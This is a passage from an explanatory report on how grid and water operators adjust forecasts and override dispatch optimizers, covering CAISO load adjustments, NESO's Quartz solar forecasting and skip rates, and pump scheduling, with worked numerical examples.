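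The market monitor accepts that operators need to adjust forecasts, and lists securing extra ramping capacity (plants able to raise their output quickly) among the reasons. But it objects that the added demand, which nobody will consume, makes electricity more expensive in the 15-minute run than in the 5-minute run. Also, because the extra margin appears in the market as demand, owners of flexible plants can't compete openly to supply it. *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (Kurlinski 2026), the monitor's presentation of its findings, recommends that CAISO buy flexible capacity to cover uncertainty several hours ahead.

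The 2025 figures suggest that much of the evening adjustment was reserve. Operators added 970 MW more in the 15-minute run than in the 5-minute run. If they had expected demand to be 1,400 MW above the forecast, they would have had little reason to remove two thirds of that a few minutes later. Newer information can explain such a change on a single evening, but it is unlikely to explain an average difference this large over a year.

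An analyst would measure how much the adjustments corrected the forecast by comparing its error with and without them. Suppose the forecast is 40,000 MW, the operator raises it to 41,400 MW, and demand turns out to be 40,300 MW. The adjustment increased the error from 300 to 1,100 MW. It may still have been a reasonable precaution, so the operator's log has to record whether it was meant as a correction or a precaution.

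CAISO has since tried two ways to avoid real-time adjustments. One was a pilot to remove their causes, which ran from late December 2025 to early March 2026. Operators used hour-ahead adjustments only 1.3% of the time in January and 0.5% in February, and CAISO reports that transfers between areas then differed less between the 15-minute and 5-minute runs. It also found more generation ready to respond in most 5-minute periods than a year earlier.

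This is good evidence that operators did not need 1,400 MW every winter evening, but weaker evidence about summer, when demand is higher. Batteries also discharged more than 12,000 MW at evening peaks, so operators had a fast alternative that was smaller in earlier years. In August 2026, a market participant was still asking CAISO to analyse what drives real-time adjustments and how they affect the market (CAISO, 2026).

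The other change came on 1 May 2026, when CAISO began to buy imbalance reserve, a priced product that covers much of the uncertainty between the day-ahead forecast and real time. Operators then made no day-ahead adjustments in May. CAISO's July *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) reports that they made adjustments in only 19 hours in June, of up to 810 MW.

Operators still needed a margin after the adjustments ended. From May to July, the day-ahead check secured an average of about 1,550 MW of upward backup capacity, compared with 1,470 MW a year earlier, although the later figure includes two small additional areas. Payments for the new reserve totaled about $10.6 million over the three months. The monitor was therefore right that a market could price much of this margin, but the operators did need one. It is less clear how large the margin should be, since CAISO found that the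 grid used little of the new reserve relative to the forecast errors, because other plants covered most of them.

### Quartz Solar and the reserve calculation

A better forecast should reduce the need for both adjustments and reserve. Quartz Solar, a British machine-learning tool that the non-profit Open Climate Fix developed with NESO, offers a way to estimate the reduction. Its purpose, according to NESO's *PV Nowcasting*, was to see whether better solar forecasts would allow less spinning reserve (plants that run below full output so that they can raise it quickly).

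Ordinary weather forecasts update every few hours and can miss fast-moving cloud. Quartz combines them with satellite images and recent solar output. A neural network predicts solar output for the next six hours in each area where local networks connect to the national grid, and Quartz adds up the results. Beyond eight hours, a model based on decision trees predicts the national total directly. Quartz blends the two forecasts for the period between six and eight hours ahead.

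NESO's *NIA Project Close Down Report Document* (2026) reports that NESO's existing forecast in 2021 had an average absolute error of 650 MW. The first stage of development reduced this to 233 MW for forecasts up to two hours ahead, and a later model reached 190 MW. The developers trained these models on data from 2020 and tested them on data from 2021, but one year is a short test period.

For normally distributed errors, the standard deviation is about 1.25 times the average absolute error. To cover the shortfall in 99% of periods, the grid company needs reserve of 2.33 standard deviations:

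reserve = 2.33 × 1.25 × average absolute error.

| Forecast | Average error | Standard deviation | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| NESO's forecast in 2021 | 650 MW | 813 MW | 1,890 MW |
| Quartz, first stage | 233 MW | 291 MW | 680 MW |
| Quartz, later model | 190 MW | 238 MW | 550 MW |

When the project tested Quartz with NESO's reserve-setting model on past data, the reserve fell by at most 96 MW per half hour. This is much less than the saving of about 1,210 MW that the calculation above gives for the first version of Quartz.

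Part of the difference arises because reserve also has to cover errors in demand and wind. Independent errors partly cancel, so their standard deviations do not add up. If the other errors have a standard deviation of 1,500 MW, the combined figure is √(1,500² + 813²) = 1,706 MW with the old solar forecast and √(1,500² + 291²) = 1,528 MW with Quartz. The reserve needed then falls by 2.33 × 178 = 415 MW. The reduction is smaller still if NESO has to set the reserve many hours ahead, when satellite images are less useful, or if it must hold a minimum in case a power station fails.

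The calculation can also leave operators with far too little reserve, because large errors are much more common than the normal distribution implies. NESO's *May 2026 Monthly Reported Metrics Incentives Report* (2026) gives an average day-ahead demand error of 735 MW, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 919 MW. The largest error that month was 5,200 MW, for a half hour on 2 May. If errors were normally distributed, one this large would occur about once in 3,800 years.

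Average forecast error is a poor guide to how much reserve to hold because it mixes easy days with hard ones. If errors have a standard deviation of 250 MW in 95% of periods and 1,500 MW in the other 5%, the average absolute error is only about 250 MW. An engineer who assumes a normal distribution and wants to limit shortages to one period in 1,000 would hold about 960 MW of reserve. With that reserve, demand would exceed supply in about 13 periods in 1,000, and meeting the target would take about 3,100 MW. Hard periods also tend to come one after another on the same hot or stormy day, so batteries that cover the first may be empty for later ones.

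In May 2026, record heat in Britain coincided with a school holiday, and NESO attributed the days with the worst average forecast errors mainly to changes in people's behaviour. It said that AI and machine-learning models in general "struggle to cope with changing conditions". Its new solar models did well under clear or fully overcast skies but needed improvement when conditions changed.

Quartz makes large errors less common. NESO recorded solar errors of 1,000 MW on 23% of days with one of its older forecasts and on 5% of days with Quartz. That is still often enough that operators have to plan for such errors. They must also plan for failures of the tool itself. Parts of the code broke on a leap day, and even 99.5% availability would allow almost 44 hours without a forecast each year.

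Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) claims that Quartz avoids at least £30 million in imbalance costs and about 300,000 tonnes of CO₂ a year. The project's closing report has a similar estimate for reserve and adds more than £40 million from better demand forecasts. The demand figure relies on a rule of thumb that cutting the demand error by 10 MW saves £20 million a year. The project found that Quartz cuts this error by 8%, and by the same rule an 8% cut to the 735 MW error of May 2026 would save almost £120 million a year. These are all projections, and comparing balancing costs with and without the tool in similar weather would be far more convincing.

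### Showing operators the range

A probabilistic forecast gives a range of outcomes with their probabilities, which lets operators tell an easy day from a hard one. A typical screen shows a central line inside a shaded band that runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Output should fall below the band 10% of the time and above it another 10%.

Suppose the central forecast for solar output is 6,000 MW on two days, one clear and one with broken cloud. The 10th percentile is 5,600 MW on the clear day and 4,500 MW on the cloudy day. An operator who wants to cover nine cases out of ten holds 400 MW of reserve on the clear day and 1,500 MW on the cloudy day, a difference that a single-number forecast would not show.

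Quartz has a probabilistic display for the control room. One of the room's large screens showed the project's forecasts for over two years, and engineers consulted them daily. This use shows that operators found the forecasts useful, but not whether the uncertainty band changed how much reserve they held.

California operators have used percentiles to set the day-ahead adjustment. In 2025, according to CAISO's market monitor, they covered the 97.5th percentile of uncertainty on 4% of days, the 75th on 11% and the 50th on 33%, and made no adjustment on the other 52%. This is better than adding a habitual round number because the operator has to state how much risk the grid should carry that day.

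The result should fall outside the band one time in five, so a single miss does not prove that the forecast was bad. Operators can judge the band only by counting how often results fall outside it over many days. They also cannot multiply the probabilities of successive half hours. If the result has a 10% chance of falling below the band in each half hour, the chance that it does so three times in a row is much higher than 0.1%, because the same cloud may cause all three misses.

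Open Climate Fix also tested its model on 50 versions of the weather forecast, each with slightly different conditions. This improved accuracy by 5% and reduced large errors by up to 12%. A national run would take about 25 minutes, which is acceptable for planning the evening but slow for tracking a passing cloud. The project concluded that such data are hard to grasp quickly without good visual displays, and it has not yet added the method to the live service.

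### What research on human correction suggests

In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies and compared the statistical forecasts, the versions staff adjusted and the actual sales. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to improve it most, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve the forecast than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

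A plausible reason is that people make large changes when they know something specific, such as the date of a sales promotion, and small ones when they feel they ought to contribute. The same is probably true in control rooms. An operator who knows that a steelworks will keep running has information that the model lacks, but one who adds 50 MW because the curve looks low probably doesn't. A company could require operators to give a reason for every adjustment, then check which reasons led to better forecasts.

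The finding about upward changes applies less well to power grids. Fildes and colleagues attributed it to optimism about sales. Grid operators add megawatts because a shortage is worse than a surplus, so they may make an upward change deliberately even if it reduces accuracy. Operators also see the result within minutes or hours, which gives them more chances to learn than a monthly sales forecast does.

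Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) studied the opposite problem in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their experiments, people could earn money by predicting outcomes such as how well business students would do, and they chose whether to rely on a statistical model or on human judgement. Those who had first seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than a person. In later experiments by the same researchers, people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly, and allowing larger adjustments made little difference.

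Unlike the participants, grid operators have training, colleagues and long experience with a tool, but they may still react in a similar way after an expensive forecast error. ERCOT notes that power system experts can be reluctant to trust machine-learning recommendations whose reasoning they can't see, especially when reliability is crucial. Letting operators make small adjustments might keep them from abandoning a good forecast, though Fildes and colleagues' results suggest that many of those adjustments would make it slightly worse. That loss of accuracy may be acceptable if the size of the adjustments is tightly limited.

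Losing trust after an error can also be rational. A 1,000 MW error on the first day of an unprecedented heat wave may mean that the patterns in the training data no longer hold. The same error under broken cloud may be one of the occasional large errors the tool has always made, in which case operators have no reason to switch it off. Operators need to know which kind of error they are seeing, and a record of the tool's performance in similar weather would help them more than its overall average.

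### When the forecast misses

Demand can depart far from its usual pattern, as it did during the winter storm of December 2022. Temperatures in the eastern United States fell very quickly just before Christmas, when demand is normally low. PJM expected demand to peak at about 127,000 MW on 23 December, but it reached about 136,000 MW, roughly 9,000 MW above the forecast.

PJM avoided cutting off customers, but according to the joint inquiry by NERC and the federal energy regulator, several grid companies further south disconnected about 5,400 MW of demand in all, and a load-shedding tool failed at one utility. The forecasts were only part of the cause. At the worst point, unplanned failures had taken about 90,000 MW of generation out of service across the eastern grid. The cold raised demand and stopped power stations at the same time, so a reserve calculation that treated the two as independent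 would have been far too optimistic.

Much smaller errors can cause problems when the grid is already weak. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2026) describes an incident in which severe weather had disconnected 17 transmission lines. Demand was 300 MW higher than expected, and wind output was below its forecast. Trouble at an important power plant made generation differ from the operators' plan by 350 MW, and solar output fell from 200 MW at 6:30 p.m. to 25 MW an hour later.

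Operators found that losing one more 345 kV line could make the voltage unstable. Heavily loaded lines consume reactive power, and if the grid can't supply enough of it, the voltage may collapse, which is the reverse of the Iberian problem. The software that checks voltage stability also failed to find a solution under these conditions, so operators couldn't use it to determine how much margin remained.

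The operators looked for alternatives to disconnecting customers. The customers who had agreed to reduce their demand could not reduce it enough. Some power stations could have switched over from a neighbouring grid, but they were under contract there and the request was refused. The largest local plant had trouble starting its steam unit, and the direct-current link that might have brought emergency power also had problems. All other controllable generation was already at its maximum, so the operators disconnected customers before the next line could fail.

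Reserve elsewhere would have helped little unless the remaining lines could carry it into the area. A national forecast error of 300 MW would hardly have mattered on an ordinary evening, but this one coincided with line failures in one place. One corrective action was to allow for uncertainty in operators' advance studies, when they can still start another plant or cancel an export.

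## Accepting or refusing an optimizer's dispatch

An operator who receives an optimizer's dispatch can accept it or choose other plants. Britain has unusually good public data on these choices, because NESO publishes how much energy it buys from expensive units while cheaper ones are available. Many of these purchases have causes other than operators overruling the optimizer, and some follow the optimizer's own advice.

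### From zonal advice to bulk dispatch

NESO makes its final corrections to supply and demand through the Balancing Mechanism, a market that opens about an hour before delivery. An offer is an owner's price for raising a plant's output, and a bid is the price for lowering it. A battery's bid can also be for charging.

LCP Delta's *BM Skip Rates Phase 2 Report* (2024), a consultants' study for NESO, says that large coal, nuclear and gas stations dominated the grid when this market opened in 2001, and that the control room's systems developed around them. The older software calculates the cheapest output for every unit, then adds up the results in each zone to set a target for that zone. Operators met these targets by instructing units themselves. The zones are groups of units and don't match the parts of the network that share a limit. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* lists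 the zones as North, South, Wind, Battery and Pumped Storage, and says the grouping helps manage workload and suits the algorithm.

This arrangement put batteries at a disadvantage, because operators could send one instruction to a gas plant instead of a dozen to small units. In December 2023 the grid company launched the Open Balancing Platform, which can send instructions to many units in one step. *GCDF* (2023), a set of slides from National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor, shows that the company planned to start with batteries and small units.

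Bukhsh, who wrote the platform's bulk dispatch optimizer, told Utility Week that the operator enters a requirement, such as 100 MW within 15 minutes, and the optimizer returns instructions for particular units. It is a conventional optimizer with the market's rules written into it. *Balancing the great British electricity system* (Bukhsh and Bejan, 2024) describes the original model, which helps operators formulate the requirement and find cheap ways to meet it. According to NESO's *OBP Update*, the optimizer is designed to produce a bulk solution in about 60 seconds. A separate fast version, for when the frequency needs immediate correction, should take less than 10 seconds.

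Bulk dispatch falls between approval mode and autopilot. According to NESO, the operator decides how much power the grid needs, the optimizer chooses the units, and the platform sends the instructions automatically. An operator who dislikes the choice can change the requirement or instruct a unit manually. But checking 20 instructions one by one would use up most of the time saved, so operators now control dispatch mainly by setting the requirement.

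At first, the new platform kept the zones. Its optimizer had to meet zonal targets still set by the older software, so it found the cheapest units in each zone, which might not be the cheapest in the country. NESO planned to replace the older algorithm with a national optimizer in 2025. In March 2026, it presented dispatch across all zones as one of the platform's improvements. Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026* describes a further plan for operators to set the limit for a congested part of the network and the optimizer to choose units within that limit.

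### What counts as a skip

A skip occurs when NESO passes over a cheaper available unit for a dearer one. LCP Delta's method measures this in five-minute periods. For each period, an analyst takes the amount of energy NESO bought, finds the cheapest combination of units that could have supplied it, and compares this with the units NESO actually used:

skip rate = energy in the cheapest combination that NESO did not take / total energy NESO needed.

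NESO first excludes actions that it took for network reasons, such as relieving an overloaded line, and units that can't respond at short notice. For offers in the first seven months of 2024, LCP Delta calculated a skip rate of 71% when it counted every action and 46% after these exclusions.

NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Project updates* (2025) gives a worked example of the skip rate. NESO needs 5 MWh and buys it in 1 MWh blocks, but only three of those blocks are among the five cheapest available. It has skipped 2 MWh, so the skip rate is 2/5 = 40%. NESO buys one of the more expensive blocks to position a unit for frequency response, and one of the skipped units is already providing that service. Excluding both from the calculation leaves 1 MWh skipped out of 4 MWh needed, a skip rate of 1/4 = 25%.

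The operators' actions are the same in both calculations. The correction doesn't always lower the skip rate, because it reduces the energy needed as well as the energy skipped. For offers in March 2025, it cut the skipped energy by 24% but raised the skip rate from 33% to 34%.

A skip also differs from an override, because either can happen without the other. Suppose NESO needs 100 MW, the older software assigns 60 MW to the South zone and 40 MW to the Battery zone, and operators accept the optimizer's choice in both zones. If the last 20 MW in the South costs £100 per megawatt-hour while an unused battery offers 20 MW at £85, NESO has skipped the battery without anyone overriding the optimizer. An operator who rejects a recommended gas plant and uses a cheaper battery has overridden the optimizer and prevented a skip.

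In November 2025, NESO listed further reasons why units are skipped. A unit may reject its instruction, its technical limits may make it unsuitable, or the optimizer may be solving a different problem from the one the skip rate is based on. Operators may also depart from the cheapest dispatch to manage a risk. Only this last reason clearly involves an operator's judgement, so the skip rate doesn't measure how often operators overrule the software.

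### The record since 2025

The overall skip rate fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% in December, according to *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* by Dyke, NESO's director of system operations. NESO attributes the fall to the new platform, better information and a tool that shows operators the current skip rate and which units to instruct next to keep it low. NESO also added dispatch staff.

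In November 2025, NESO corrected a programming error that had inflated the rate for bids. The correction does not explain any of the fall, because the corrected figures for January 2025, 49% for bids and 37% for offers, still combine to about 43%.

In a February letter, *Skip Rate Reduction Target*, Dyke (2026) set a target of 30% for the average skip rate from January to June. NESO missed it, averaging 31%, although the rate in May was exactly 30%. The target used the measure that counts units on frequency response as available, as in the 40% version of the example. Many market participants wanted batteries to have the same skip rate as fossil-fuel plants, but Dyke declined to set targets for each technology.

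ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* reports a larger improvement for batteries over the same half-year. NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) shows that the improvement did not last into the summer.

| Period | All units | Batteries |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 43% | 47% |
| December 2025 | 32% | 42% |
| January to June 2025 | 41% | 49% |
| January to June 2026 | 31% | 38% |
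| July 2025 | 42% | 44% |
| July 2026 | 39% | 44% |

The overall skip rate was lower in July 2026 than a year earlier because NESO needed 25% more balancing energy, while the skipped energy rose less, from 205 to 241 gigawatt-hours (GWh). For batteries, both the energy in the cheapest combination and the energy skipped grew about 2.7 times, so NESO used batteries far more but skipped them at nearly the same rate when they were cheapest.

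### What skips cost

NESO estimates the cost of these skips by subtracting the price of the cheapest combination from what it paid in each five-minute period. LCP Delta's *Materiality of skip rates* (2025) repeated the calculation for January to September 2025 and got the same result, an average of £2.95 million a month. All of NESO's balancing actions cost £302 million in July 2026, so skips of this kind probably account for about 1% of the total.

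The estimate is likely to be too high for the actions it covers. It assumes that operators know exactly how much energy they will need. It also treats every five-minute period separately, although a battery that discharges now may have nothing left an hour later. The estimated cost fell by about 10% when NESO limited each battery to two full cycles a day, and by about 25% when the limit was one cycle.

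However, the estimate leaves out NESO's actions to manage the network, such as reducing generation behind a congested line. LCP Delta regards this as a major gap. NESO has developed a method to measure skips in these actions too, but an expensive unit may be the right choice for them because it also supports the voltage or relieves a second line.

LCP Delta checked the arithmetic but took NESO's data as correct. An independent check of the data has become more valuable since then because NESO's record-keeping has come under scrutiny, though this scrutiny doesn't show that the skip data are wrong. NESO's *Incentives June 2026 (Q1) Report* (2026) disclosed that whistleblower allegations about operational decisions and records had led to an outside investigation. In November, Prickett's *Governance and culture failings at UK power grid operator* (2026) described a report that found serious failings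 and said they undermined transparency. The chief executive then resigned while regulatory investigations continued, according to Business Quarter's *NESO chief resigns amid governance scrutiny* (2026).

### The battery owners' complaint

Battery owners have complained for years that the control room ignores them. In an open letter, the Electricity Storage Network, a trade group, put the average skip rate for large batteries at 80% between November 2022 and May 2023. LCP Delta's figures for that year were higher, at 93% for battery offers and 94% for bids, though the firm had not yet excluded units that were unsuitable at short notice. In 2024, leading developers protested in another open letter that NESO was using more expensive gas plants instead.

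Battery owners still have grounds for complaint. Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) found that batteries offered more than twice as much energy in summer 2026 as in the previous summer, but NESO took almost the same amount as the year before. In August it took only 5% of the battery offers that were "in merit", or cheap enough to use, according to Modo Energy's *ME BESS GB*.

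NESO's own measure could show a skip rate far below 95% despite this 5%. Suppose NESO needs 100 MWh, batteries offer 1,000 MWh at £90, and NESO takes 99 MWh from them and 1 MWh from a gas plant at £150. LCP Delta's earlier method counted every offer below the most expensive accepted price, so NESO would have skipped 901 of 1,000 MWh, or about 90%. The current method counts only the 100 MWh that NESO needed, so it would have skipped 1%. The 90% figure matters to a battery owner estimating the chance of selling, but the 1% figure is a better measure of whether NESO paid too much.

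LCP Delta calculated that skipped offers cost batteries about £6.5 million in income over nine months, but that skipped bids saved them £8.4 million in payments to NESO. The saving was not necessarily a gain, because a battery that doesn't pay to charge also doesn't get the electricity.

Dyke replies that security makes some skips unavoidable. Operators took more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, and they have to consider network limits and each unit's condition as well as prices. This is a sound reason for some skips, but it can't justify a particular one unless NESO can say which risk the operator was managing.

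To explain the rise in June and July, NESO says that operators may have committed slow plants early to be sure of having enough power, and kept batteries for later because they respond quickly. By the time conditions changed, NESO had already bought the expensive energy, and the batteries stood idle.

Holding a battery back can be cheaper over a whole day. Suppose a battery has 50 MWh to sell at £90/MWh, a gas plant costs £100/MWh in the afternoon, and the only alternative during an evening shortage will cost £300/MWh. Using gas in the afternoon costs an extra £500 and counts as a skip, but saving the battery for the evening avoids £10,500 of extra cost. An operator who tried only to minimise the skip rate would therefore make the day £10,000 more expensive. If the shortage never comes, holding the battery back wastes £500.

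At NESO's January 2026 forum, a participant asked why NESO kept batteries idle instead of openly buying more reserve. NESO answered that it doesn't accept this practice as a reason for skipping a battery and that it counts these skips in its skip rate. It is also reviewing how much reserve it buys. The argument resembles the one over California's load adjustments.

CAISO reports load adjustments in megawatts, while NESO reports the share of energy it bought out of price order, so the two companies' figures are not comparable. After a load adjustment, the optimizer still chooses the cheapest plants to meet the higher demand, so even an unnecessary adjustment would lead to few purchases out of price order. To find out which operators intervene at greater cost, an analyst would have to rerun both dispatches without the interventions.

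### NESO's root-cause analysis

NESO tried to separate these causes in an analysis it finished in April 2026. Workshops and a first look at the data produced 38 hypotheses in six groups, from software errors to operators' discretion. Analysts then tested 25 of the hypotheses with more than 25 datasets and 70 variables, or over 420 counting earlier values of the same variables, according to NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes*.

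The analysts began with correlations and tested whether a suspected cause helped predict later skips. They then trained models to predict skips from many conditions at once, and finally used causal models, which try to estimate the effect of changing one condition while the others stay the same. They compared more than 8,000 combinations of causal models.

They classified each effect by the following thresholds, and used their judgement where more than one measure was relevant.

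| Measure | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the skip rate | Under 0.5% | 0.5% to 2% | Over 2% |
| Share of skipped or out-of-price-order energy affected | Under 1% | 1% to 5% | Over 5% |
| Correlation | Under 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 | Over 0.7 |

The first row also applies to the causal models' estimated effects, so a "strong" cause may affect only slightly more than 5% of the skipped energy.

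| Effect | Main suspected causes |
|---|---|
| Strong | Allocation of energy between zones; reserve contracts; mandatory frequency response |
| Moderate | The older dispatch advice; characteristics of the new platform; failed communication links; wind forecast errors; capacity kept free before the evening peak |
| Weak | Differences between individual operators; demand forecast errors; difficult system conditions; frequency swings; limits on how fast units change output |

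The two contract effects are mostly faults in the measure. A unit with a reserve contract must keep some capacity free, so it isn't really available for ordinary balancing, even if its price is lower. Dispatching it anyway would defeat the purpose of the contract. NESO has produced figures that correct for frequency response, and it plans to account for reserve as well.

In the zonal effect, NESO skipped a cheap unit in one zone because it had bought more expensive energy in another. NESO classified these skips under operators' discretion, but the zones come from how the control room divides its work and from the older algorithm. The effect deserves more attention from software engineers, because a better national optimizer could prevent such skips without operators changing their habits.

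The analysis found only a minor relationship between individual operators' decisions and skips. An operator's total experience made little difference. The relationship was moderate for operators with few shifts in the data, but NESO warns of clear limitations.

People with few shifts would probably look unusually good or bad by chance, even if everyone made the same decisions. Suppose the skip rate varies from shift to shift with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, whoever is on duty. The standard error of the average is then 10/√100 = 1 point over 100 shifts and 10/√4 = 5 points over four. People with few shifts are not necessarily novices either, because an experienced engineer who rarely covers a shift would be in the same group.

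Operators may still have considerable influence as a group even if the effect of individuals is weak. If they all keep batteries back before the evening peak, comparing operators will show no difference, though the shared practice may cause many skips. The separate result for capacity kept free before the peak, which was moderate and clear for some units, suggests that this happens. Retraining a few people would be the wrong response to a practice that the whole control room follows.

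### What the causal models can establish

The models help rule out simple explanations. NESO at first found that skips were correlated with the volume of actions it took to create reserve, but more detailed causal modelling suggested the correlation was probably spurious. For example, a hot evening with little wind could increase both the need for reserve and the number of skips without either causing the other. NESO also found that errors in the day-ahead demand forecast had no measurable effect on skips, so improving that forecast might do little for the skip rate.

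To find a real cause, however, a model needs data on the conditions that influenced both the decision and the result. If a power station telephones to warn of a failing pump, the operator may use another plant, and the data will show only that the station was skipped, not why. In its description of a related NESO project, the Energy Networks Association says that the reasoning behind dispatch lacks "centralised clarity". The project predicts the number and volume of instructions, then examines which factors most affect the predictions. The association calls this method indirect, but says that examining so many instructions directly would be impractical.

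One of NESO's methods, DirectLiNGAM, assumes that effects are linear and never loop back, and that no unrecorded condition influences two of the variables. Yet NESO found that many relationships were non-linear, intermittent or contradictory. Operators can also see the current skip rate and act to reduce it, so the skip rate can influence its own causes. With thousands of model combinations, some will also fit past data well by chance.

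NESO could get stronger evidence by dispatching across all zones on randomly chosen days and keeping the zones on others, with operators free to intervene on both. If there were fewer skips on the days without zones, hidden differences in weather or staffing would be unlikely to explain the drop. The published results are a good guide to which changes to try first, but not a reliable way to predict how much each would achieve.

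### Better battery data

Operators in Britain's control room have a good reason to distrust the cheapest dispatch, and a planned change would address it. They know how much power a battery can deliver but have only a rough idea of how long it can keep going. An operator who fears that the battery will run out may reasonably prefer an expensive gas plant.

Under the old 30-minute rule, a battery's owner declares only as much power as the battery could sustain for half an hour. The owner of a 100 MW battery with 25 MWh left would declare 50 MW, because that would use all 25 MWh in half an hour. The operator then can't see that the battery could deliver 100 MW for 15 minutes. To plan beyond the half hour, NESO has to assume how much energy will remain, a method it describes as imprecise.

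GC0166, a change to the technical rules for Britain's grid, adds two figures in megawatt-hours. The maximum delivery offer is the most extra energy NESO can instruct a unit to supply, and the maximum delivery bid is the equivalent for charging or reducing output. Owners must hold back the energy they need for reserve and other contracts, and make the rest available. The old power limits remain, but they no longer have to represent stored energy as well.

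NESO also plans to model each battery's stored energy into the following day, using its charge level, efficiency and limits on daily use. The optimizer could then compare the value of discharging a battery now with that of saving its energy for the evening. At present, operators often have to judge this themselves, and a decision to hold a battery back raises the skip rate even when it is correct.

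Even with better data, operators would still have reasons to overrule the optimizer. Better data won't correct a poor allocation between zones, and an operator would need to intervene if a battery held less energy than declared. The new system also depends more on communication. After each instruction, NESO must receive new figures from the battery before it can send the next one, so a failed link could leave a fully charged battery idle. NESO's analysis had already found that failed links measurably increased skipped energy.

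The rule took effect on 5 November 2025, but NESO did not expect to be ready to use the data until June 2026. ESS News attributes lower skip rates partly to new communication arrangements from that November, but the new energy figures can hardly explain a fall that took place mostly in 2025. In August 2026 NESO still described the change to its skip measure as upcoming, and it has not published an estimate of how far skips should fall.

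NESO will move batteries to the new system one at a time, so it could run a fairly good test of the benefit by comparing the skip rate of batteries that have switched with that of similar ones still waiting, in the same weather and with the same operators on shift. The comparison would be misleading if the owners with the best equipment switched first, so NESO would learn most by choosing the order at random.

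## Running pumps, sewers and dams with forecasts

Much like a grid operator who saves a battery for the evening, water operators must decide how much water to keep and how much space to leave before they know how much people will use or how much rain will fall. They want drinking water tanks full before people wake up and storm tanks empty before it rains. A dam that both supplies a city and protects it from floods needs stored water and empty space at the same time, so keeping more water leaves less room for a flood.

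| Task | Forecast | What the software does | What operators may change | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water supply | Demand over the next day | Schedules pumps and valves | Tank limits, which pumps are available, manual starts | Usually hours |
| Sewers | Rain and inflow over the next few hours | Sets gates, valves and pumps | Storage limits, gates out of service, return to local control | Minutes |
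| Dams | Rain and river flow over the next few days | Predicts lake levels and tests release plans | Releases, within a written manual | Hours to days |

Machine learning is most useful for forecasting water demand, because a model can learn from past consumption, temperature and the day of the week, as it does for electricity demand. The sewer and dam forecasts described below come mainly from physical models of the atmosphere, the land and the pipes.

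### Pumping at night

A pump scheduler is an optimizer for a water network. Autodesk's *Scheduler Interface*, a guide to one such program, lists the limits a schedule must meet, normally over 24 hours. They include pressures, flow speeds, the age of the water, and the minimum, maximum and final level of each tank. The program is a conventional optimizer because it uses a genetic algorithm, which generates many schedules, combines and alters the best ones, and repeats the process.

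The limit on the final level prevents the optimizer from saving money by leaving the tank nearly empty at the end of the day. The optimizer would otherwise do so because today's calculation gives no value to water needed tomorrow. KYPipe's *Optimal Pump Scheduling*, which describes a similar program, gives the example of a tank that must end the period at least as full as it began.

Suppose a tank holds 3,000 m³ at 10 p.m. and operators want at least 2,000 m³ in it at all times. One pump delivers 800 m³ an hour and uses 0.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per cubic metre. Electricity costs 10p per kWh from midnight to 5 a.m. and 30p at other times. Forecast customer demand is 200 m³ an hour until 5 a.m., 400 m³ from 5 to 6 a.m., and 1,400 m³ an hour from 6 to 9 a.m.

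| | Pumping at night only | With 75 minutes of extra pumping before midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Level at 10 p.m. | 3,000 m³ | 3,000 m³ |
| Level at midnight | 2,600 m³ | 3,600 m³ |
| Level at 5 a.m. | 5,600 m³ | 6,600 m³ |
| Level at 6 a.m. | 5,200 m³ | 6,200 m³ |
| Level at 9 a.m. | 1,000 m³ | 2,000 m³ |
| Cost of electricity | £200 | £350 |

Pumping only at night is £150 cheaper, but it leaves the tank 1,000 m³ below its 2,000 m³ minimum before the morning peak. An optimizer given that minimum will choose the more expensive schedule by itself. If engineers forgot to enter the minimum, or set it at 1,000 m³, an operator has to notice the problem and start the pump early.

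The operator could also wait and run the pump for 75 minutes after 6 a.m. That costs the same, and by then the operator can see whether demand is following the forecast. But if the pump fails to start at 6 a.m., the operator has much less time to find another source. The 2,000 m³ left in the tank would last 86 minutes at peak demand. The optimizer rates the two schedules equally unless engineers include the probability of pump failure. A wider failure can drain a whole city's tanks, as happened in Richmond, Virginia, in January 2025.

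Keeping every tank full would give operators more margin against failure, but water that stands too long loses its chlorine. Operators who override a schedule to keep tanks fuller may therefore worsen water quality a day or two later.

### Leaving automatic mode

The Canadian Water and Wastewater Association (CWWA, 2021) asked utilities which kind of pump optimization they preferred: advice only, full automatic control, or a hybrid in which the software controls part of the pumping equipment. Advice only was slightly more popular than the other options overall, but every utility that already had such software chose the hybrid.

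Experience with the software may have made these utilities more willing to give it some control, or utilities already comfortable with automation may have been the first to buy it. Even full automatic control, as the survey describes it, makes exceptions for pump maintenance and emergencies, so operators need to know how to run the pumps by hand however much control the software has.

The survey covers preferences and can't show what happens on shift. Water utilities do not appear to publish how often or why operators leave automatic mode, so water supply has no data comparable to California's hourly load adjustments or Britain's skip rates. One likely reason is that water utilities usually own their pumps, so no outside owners press for the data as Britain's battery owners did.

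A utility could produce useful figures on manual takeovers from its existing SCADA records. It would need to log when an operator took over a pump, the tank level at the time, the reason, and when the pump returned to automatic control. The reasons matter more than the number of takeovers, because taking over for a planned repair is an intended use of the system, but an operator who takes over every hot afternoon has probably found a fault in the demand forecast.

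The share of hours in automatic mode could also be misleading. A pump that runs automatically for 98% of the year is under manual control for about 175 hours. If those hours fall during burst mains and heat waves, there is little record of how the optimizer performs when a mistake would do the most harm, and operators get little practice running the pump in ordinary conditions.

### Making room in a sewer

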